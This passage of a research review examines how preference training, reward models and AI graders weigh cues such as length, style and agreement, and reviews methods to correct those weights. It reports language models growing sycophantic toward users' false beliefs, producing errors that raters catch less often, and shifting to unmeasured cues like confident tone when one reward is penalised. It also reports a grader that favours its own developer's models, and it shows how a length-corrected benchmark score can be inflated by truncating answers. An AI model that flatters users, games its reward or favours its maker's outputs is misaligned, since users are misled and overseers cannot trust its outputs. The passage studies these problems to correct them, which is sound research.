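Shifts can also build up when developers repeat the training. In each round, the AI writes new answers, a model picks the better ones, and the AI learns from those picks. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that features such as style and tone drifted further from the original human data with each round. To counter this, they assigned features to new prompts in the same proportions as in the human data and instructed the AI to write accordingly. Answers also grew less in length, although they had not designed the method for that. However, the method preserves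 the original raters' preferences, including mistaken ones.

### Agreement with users

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, so optimizing for their preferences might increase sycophancy. Early observations fit this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' finding that stronger optimization of Claude 2 against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. AI judges can also push models toward sycophancy if their instructions treat validation or deference as support.

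Shapira and colleagues tested when reward models favor replies that agree with the user. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, had a language model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary replies, agreement rose on those prompts as the number of replies grew, and fell on the others. The overall effect of optimization therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

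That may be one reason measurements of whole training pipelines are so uneven. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three families of open models with published versions from each stage of training. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, sided with users' opinions, and validated people who asked for advice. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training.

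Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. On the opinion test, the OLMo 3 model's sycophancy rose most after preference training, when the model was trained on tasks with checkable answers, which uses no preference ratings.

These results are strong evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models, but raters may still have contributed indirectly. AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the models trained on it could have picked up raters' weights by imitation. The preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. All three models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

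Different kinds of sycophancy may also arise at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models trained only to predict text already shifted toward an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. They largely kept their answers when the user simply objected, but every model with further training gave way more often. That further training included both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the overall comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

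In the tests by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, models with no further training gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. The difference may arise because the researchers objected with a series of increasingly forceful arguments, some with citations.

Yao and colleagues also explain why the rate of changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the effect of the user's claim is larger than the model's initial lead for its own answer. If training doubles that lead, the model will change its answer less often even though the claim affects it just as much. So a drop in measured sycophancy may mean only that the model has become more certain.

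Training a model on human feedback can also make its wrong answers harder for raters to catch. In experiments, people with limited time judged answers that a model wrote before or after this training, to questions with known solutions. They accepted wrong answers noticeably more often when the model had written them after training, although it had not become more accurate.

### Removing length and style from scores

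One way to correct a known bias is to leave the judgments alone and adjust the model fitted to them. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The length term is a fitted weight multiplied by the difference in length, rescaled so that very large differences count for little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the length term to zero after fitting gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

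Asking a GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed moved its uncorrected win rate between 23% and 64%, but its win rate corrected for length only between 42% and 52%. The correction also raised the correlation between the AlpacaEval ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, although agreement with voters is not the same as accuracy. The corrected rate still depended somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the length it was told to aim for.

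The correction also removes credit for useful material that makes an answer longer. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If a model leaves out a helpful step to save space, the regression may attribute some of its losses to length, so that they don't lower its corrected score.

Dubois and colleagues showed how a developer could exploit this. They cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where the answers were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, so correcting for length raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length weights reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

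Public leaderboards apply the same idea to style. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each model's strength from people's votes. Its style-controlled version adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, then ranks the models by strength alone. This removes the advantage a model gets from decorative formatting, but also the advantage it gets from formatting that helps the reader, such as numbered steps in assembly instructions.

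A style term corrects only for features that someone has measured. If voters also like flattery or a confident tone, a developer who optimizes for the corrected ranking still benefits from using them. Dubois and colleagues note that developers can add terms to the regression for other biases.

### Changing the training comparisons

Developers can also correct a reward model through its training data. Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons by length, so that the longer answer was no more likely to be the preferred one. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to -0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, yet the correlation with length hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62).

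Some of the lost accuracy probably came from matching raters' taste for length, which the developer meant to remove. The rest may have come from valid information in length, since people often write more when they have more to say. Measuring accuracy against raters' choices can't separate the two.

Counterfactual pairs are more selective. A developer can pad an answer without adding information and train the reward model to score both versions equally, or to score the original higher. Answers that are longer because they contain more facts stay in the training data unchanged, so the reward model can still learn to reward the facts. In the two-cue example, reducing the weight on length from 0.4 to zero would raise the gain in quality from 0.04 to 0.20.

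Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to retrain reward models that overrated cues such as jargon and vagueness. The models' rate of conflict with the human majority fell modestly, from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in their accuracy on a standard benchmark. Training on such pairs can also teach a model to ignore valid signals if the rewriting changes more than the developer intended. For example, if the padded versions contain extra caveats, the reward model may learn to ignore caveats that readers need.

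Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that would stop optimization from increasing sycophancy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief, and makes the penalty just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. Answers that agree with a user who is right keep their full reward.

The correction proposed by Shapira and colleagues requires a detector that can tell when a user is wrong and whether an answer endorses the mistake. Users and models often express agreement indirectly, and an AI trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before preference training, a correction that keeps sycophancy at its starting level would leave most of it in place.

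### When optimization moves to another cue

Training still pushes a model to score highly after a reward for length is removed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, using per-token penalties of different strengths. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
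|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy on the open questions stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact, so some of the lost accuracy may come directly from the shorter length.

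Correlated cues can explain the rise in confidence. Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 in the starting model's answers and correlate at -0.5, because hedging takes words. The reward model gives length a weight of 0.4 and confidence a weight of 0.2, and β is 1. Each cue then changes by its own weight minus half the other cue's weight:

| | Change in length | Change in confidence |
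|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.4 - 0.1 = +0.3 | 0.2 - 0.2 = 0 |
| Weight on length removed | 0 - 0.1 = -0.1 | 0.2 - 0 = +0.2 |

The weight on confidence is the same in both rows. Confidence rises when the reward for length is removed because that reward had been keeping it down.

A length penalty could increase sycophancy for the same reason. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so the penalty might favour them. In their training experiment, however, it had no statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

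Tests on fixed answers can't detect this kind of substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can get identical results on every such test, even if the developer knows the true quality of each answer. This may be because, as in the calculation with length and confidence, how far a cue moves depends on how the cues vary together in the starting model's own answers. A fixed set of answers from other sources may not show this. The same corrected reward model may therefore improve one AI and harm another.

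Even the length correction can look better than it is. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five reward models, and the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general instructions. But training rewards an AI for the better of its answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher.

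Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Twelve reported better quality after optimization but did not check the full range of other cues that might have changed. The researchers recommend optimizing at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the new answers. These checks would still miss a shift toward an unmeasured cue, such as jargon.

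## Correcting the weights with rater feedback, separate ratings and rubrics

Penalties and balanced comparisons adjust a reward model after raters have given their overall judgments. A developer can also act earlier by teaching raters to weigh cues differently, asking them for separate ratings and combining these with a formula, or writing the criteria into a rubric that an AI grader applies.

### Teaching the raters

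Psychologists have given judges several kinds of feedback. *Outcome feedback* gives the judge the right answer after each case. *Cognitive feedback* describes the judge's captured weights. *Task information* describes how the cues relate to the criterion. A rater of AI answers might hear "the answer you chose contains an error" (outcome feedback), "you usually choose the longer answer" (cognitive feedback) or "among answers we fact-checked, long ones were no more accurate than short ones" (task information).

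Karelaia and Hogarth compared the first and last blocks of trials in studies where judges practised a task. They measured progress by G × R_s, which equals the correlation between the judgments and the best weighted sum of the cues. It rises if the judge's weights improve or the judge applies them more consistently. Some environments in the table had more than one kind of feedback.

| Feedback | Environments | G × R_s at the start | Gain |
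|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Karelaia and Hogarth caution against comparing these gains directly, because the groups started at different levels and judges who start low have more room to improve. Adding each gain to its starting level puts all four groups between 0.70 and 0.77, with the judges who got no feedback at the top. In regressions that controlled for starting level and type of task, task information added about 0.1 to the gain, while outcome and cognitive feedback had no detectable effect. Task information is therefore the only kind of feedback with reliable support, but that support is modest, since it had no detectable effect on gains in achievement itself. For the rater in the earlier worked example, an extra 0.1 would raise G × R_s from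 0.60 to 0.70 and achievement from 0.47 to 0.54.

Outcome feedback may teach so little because each outcome gives very little information about any one cue. Suppose the longer of two answers is the better one 45% of the time. A rater who was told which answer was better in each pair would have to keep count over about 400 pairs to distinguish this from 50%. A developer who knows the figure can tell her in one sentence. Earlier experiments found that outcome feedback helped when there were two cues but not in complex, uncertain tasks, where it sometimes hindered learning. A rater who learns from cognitive feedback that she favours long answers still doesn't know whether she should.

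Where cues were highly correlated, G × R_s averaged 0.83 in studies that allowed learning and 0.46 in studies that did not. Where cues were uncorrelated, the two averages were nearly the same (0.73 and 0.72). This is encouraging for AI answers, whose cues are correlated, but the comparison for highly correlated cues rests on only 25 environments with different tasks.

To use task information, a developer has to measure the cue validities by checking a sample of answers against the truth. The sample has to cover each kind of prompt, and the developer has to repeat the check as training changes the AI's answers. Raters told that length is uninformative may overcorrect and mark long answers down, so it would be sensible to re-estimate their captured weights afterwards. For condolence letters there are no validities to report, so telling raters how much warmth should count tells them what the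 developer wants.

If the developer knows the validities of all the important cues, a formula can weigh those cues more consistently than a trained rater can. Training raters is worthwhile mainly when they also notice things that nobody has listed.

### Separate ratings and a fixed formula

A developer can divide the work, so that people rate accuracy, clarity and other attributes separately and a formula combines the ratings:

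score = w_1 × (accuracy rating) + w_2 × (clarity rating) + ...

The weights are then the developer's choice, whatever weights the raters would have used.

Employers and universities can use such formulas or rely on experts' overall judgments of applicants. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies that compared the two methods. The formulas never used information that the experts lacked, and the researchers adjusted for the tendency of fitted weights to predict better in the sample used to fit them than in new samples. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than the experts did. They also better predicted other outcomes at work and in education, even when the experts knew the job and the organization.

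These studies compared ways of combining information, so they don't show that people rate separate attributes well. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* notes that researchers generally see merit in breaking judgments into components, but that the issue is still controversial. Some support comes from medical school admissions. *A measurement perspective on affirmative action in U.S. medical education* cites a comparison by Hanson and colleagues in which separate ratings of the parts of an applicant's file kept independent information that holistic ratings lost.

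Some reward models already work with several attributes, and *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The HelpSteer dataset contains ratings of each answer's helpfulness and several other attributes. ArmoRM, a reward model, combines scores for several objectives using weights that depend on the context, so accuracy could count for more in a physics question than in a condolence letter. But if a developer fits such weights to people's overall preferences, they are again captured weights, and they include any undue weight people give to attributes like verbosity.

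An attribute's weight in the formula may also differ from its real influence. If clarity ratings vary three times as much as accuracy ratings, equal weights give clarity three times the influence, so the developer should first rescale the ratings to have the same spread. Unreliable ratings are harder to correct. Suppose the formula gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and layout a weight of 0.3, but accuracy ratings correlate only 0.5 with real accuracy, while layout ratings correlate 0.9 with real layout. An answer that is one standard deviation more accurate then gains 0.35 on average, and an answer whose layout is one standard deviation better gains 0.27, so the ratio falls from the intended 2.3 to 1 to only 1.3 to 1.

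People may be able to rate some attributes reliably. In a small study by Cao and colleagues, seven people compared 23 pairs of answers. Two raters agreed 62% of the time on which answer was better, but 92% of the time on which had more of a given attribute, such as detail. The researchers selected the pairs and asked about only two or three attributes for each, so agreement on ordinary pairs could be much lower.

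### The halo effect

Separate ratings are often not independent, because a rater's overall impression tends to colour the rating of each attribute. This is called the *halo effect*. Just as students' liking for a teacher coloured their opinion of the teacher's accent, a rater impressed by a long, tidy answer may rate it as more accurate without checking any of its claims.

A small halo can have a large effect once a formula adds the ratings together. Suppose people rate accuracy, relevance, clarity and tone, and each rating equals the real attribute plus 0.3 times the answer's length. Suppose also that the four attributes and length are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the ratings gives each attribute a weight of 1 and length a weight of 1.2, so length affects the sum more than any of the attributes people were asked to rate. The developer would have trouble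 noticing, because any two of the ratings would correlate at only 0.08.

Ratings of different attributes can correlate highly without a halo effect, since accurate answers may really be clearer too. Counterfactual pairs provide a better test. If raters give an answer a higher accuracy rating after an editor pads it with repetition, the padding must have influenced the rating. The developer can then subtract an estimate of the effect, or have accuracy raters check claims against a source. Having a different person rate each attribute prevents one person's impression from affecting every rating, but it doesn't help if length impresses everyone.

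### Fitting the formula to overall scores

A developer who has overall scores for a set of answers can estimate the weights by regression. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, had ten AI judges each score answers on a single quality, such as truthfulness or conciseness. They then tested how well different combinations of these scores predicted overall scores in a sample of 2,000 answers.

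| Combination | Share of variance explained (R^2) |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of the ten | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Sum of ten fitted curves, one for each judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

A language model, not people, supplied the overall scores, despite the paper's title. The model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and one character chosen at random scored each answer. The results therefore show how well one set of AI scores predicts another, not whether the formula would predict human preferences.

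The flexible models improved R^2 by only about 0.03 over linear regression. Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear baselines as regressions on either the average or the best single judge. If the linear R^2 of 0.544 came from the average, that model weighted all ten judges equally and only adjusted the scale. Equal weights would then have done nearly as well as ten separate curves, which fits the evidence from admissions and hiring. The choice of target mattered more, since the R^2 of the fitted curves rose from 0.575 to 0.695 when the researchers predicted the average score of all 14 characters.

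The judges for harmlessness, honesty and depth of explanation contributed least to the fitted curves. This ranking was based on statistical significance rather than effect size, and harmlessness may have ranked low because few answers in the sample were harmful. A developer who used the fitted weights as a reward might still give harmlessness almost no weight, so the AI's answers could become more harmful without losing much reward.

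### Rubrics and automated graders

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for a good answer. In a rubric reward, an AI grader usually checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of available points that the answer earns. For a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, a rubric might give five points for the correct dose, two for advice to check the label and one for plain language.

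An AI that doesn't know the dose can still get three of the eight points. If none of its attempts states the dose correctly, training can only reward differences on the other two criteria, which are the cues that are easy to produce here. The developer can avoid this by giving any answer with the wrong dose a score of zero, but the score is then no longer a weighted sum.

When a program adds up the points, the weights are those in the rubric, and the remaining problem is whether the grader assesses each criterion correctly. But many graders read the whole rubric and then give an overall verdict. To find out what weights they use, researchers can capture a grader's policy as Hoffman captured a clinician's.

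Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Each grader compared an answer with a baseline on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers regressed the verdict on the grader's own five scores, first as a weighted sum and then with squared terms and interactions.

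| Grader | Variance explained by a weighted sum | With squares and interactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 55% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 48% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many graders do not follow their rubric. However, the prompt stated no weights. Its instructions were to consider which criteria mattered most for the task at hand, so a grader might properly emphasize correctness in one question and style in the next, and a regression with one set of weights would miss this. The researchers also recorded a tie whenever they couldn't extract a score, which happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in the first two settings. Still, sensible changes of emphasis seem unlikely to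 explain why five criteria accounted for only a tenth of a grader's verdicts.

The five scores also ranked the answers very similarly, with most correlations above 0.93. This looks like a halo effect, but the choice of models and the rubric could also explain it. The models ranged from GPT-4 to a 125-million-parameter model from 2022, which was presumably worse on nearly every criterion. The rubric also linked two criteria by telling graders that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores dramatically but largely preserved the ranking of the models.

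A weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the benchmark's final ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion to ratings hides the graders' uncertainty. Some of the improvement could also be legitimate, because averaging over hundreds of questions cancels out random departures from a policy, as it did for Goldberg's composite judge. Rewards in training are not averaged this way, since the AI learns from the score of each answer.

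#### The policies of 19 graders

In a much larger study, Cao and colleagues collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 sources and had 21 AI graders choose a winner in each. The graders also compared the answers on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each grader's choices and analysed the weights of 19 graders, leaving out two that strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

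The regressions predicted 82% of the graders' choices on average. Each grader's weights were stable across halves of the data, with a reliability of at least 0.91. The weights of any two graders correlated at only 0.61 on average, whereas simulated graders with identical policies correlated at 0.94. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who switches graders therefore changes the weights in the reward, even if the rubric stays the same.

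Graders also differ in how they assess the attributes. When two graders chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of attribute comparisons, but this figure includes only comparisons where each grader gave the same answer in both orders. With a single reading of each pair, graders agreed no more often on attributes than on winners (about 77% for both). Agreement was lowest on some of the attributes that matter most, at 64% for factual accuracy when the winners differed, and better weights can't correct a grader's mistake about which answer is accurate.

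Cao and colleagues then tested whether a rubric moves graders toward a chosen standard. The standard was each source's reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. For each source, they found the six attributes that best predicted the labels. They either listed these as criteria in a rubric or used them in a formula with fitted weights.

| Grader | Agreement with labels, no rubric | With the rubric | With the formula |
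|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

The formula had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the labels, while the rubric only named the criteria. The rubric made the smallest grader agree with the labels more often but moved its captured weights further from those that best fitted the labels. Better agreement therefore doesn't show that a grader has adopted the intended policy.

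Neither study gave graders numerical weights, so neither tested whether graders would follow such weights. A direct test would be to tell a grader to weight accuracy at 60%, clarity at 30% and tone at 10%, then change the numbers and check whether the grader's captured weights change to match.

Rewriting a rubric can also change how strict a grader is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models decide whether answers to 600 questions were correct. More detailed prompts lowered the graders' leniency by 28.9 percentage points but rarely changed their accuracy. A shift in strictness mostly cancels out when a grader compares two answers, but it matters when the reward depends on whether an answer passes.

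Graders may also respond to things that aren't in any rubric. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's own models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, one answer fulfilled a harmful request and the other didn't, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

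### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching raters | Known cue validities | Raters still apply the new weights inconsistently |
| Separate ratings and a formula | Reliable attribute ratings with little halo | The formula ignores anything not on the form |
| A rubric with an AI grader | Weights the developer can defend, and a grader that follows them | The grader may use weights of its own |

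A formula needs defensible weights too, and they are hard to find without a criterion. Labels from an existing dataset may not provide them. In the data that Cao and colleagues collected, picking the wordier answer matched 79% of Nectar's AI-generated labels but only 27% of the labels in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. Asking users what they value may not provide them either, since PRISM participants' stated priorities predicted their ratings only weakly. A written formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

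For factual questions, it is probably best to have people or programs check accuracy separately, and to give accuracy a large, fixed weight in a formula. Equal weights are a reasonable start for attributes that everyone agrees are good, but not for length. If an AI grader applies the rubric, it is safer to have it score each criterion and have a program add the scores than to ask it for an overall verdict.

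### When important cues can't be listed

All these methods except teaching raters depend on a list of attributes, which may leave out the most important ones. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, among tasks with more than three cues, mean achievement was 0.62 when judges had to find the cues themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter supplied them. The tasks differed in other ways, but judges who look for their own cues may find useful ones that a researcher missed. Even a list of 87 attributes has gaps. When Cao and colleagues used all the training data, fine-tuning the grader matched the reference labels better than reweighting the 87 attributes for three of the four graders they tested.

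A developer doesn't have to choose between a list and an overall judgment, because the overall rating can be one more term in the formula. The benefit depends on the rater's residual agreement, C. With the best weights for everything, the accuracy of the combination is

sqrt(R_e^2 + C^2 (1 - R_e^2))

If the listed attributes alone reach an accuracy of 0.70, adding a typical expert's overall rating, with a C of 0.17, raises it only to 0.71. This average again hides rare but serious errors, so the form should also let raters report problems that the list doesn't cover. If the list is poor and reaches only 0.30, and the rater's C is 0.50, adding the overall rating raises accuracy to 0.56. Fiction and humour are probably closer to the second case, since written criteria captured less of people's preferences there than in code or law.
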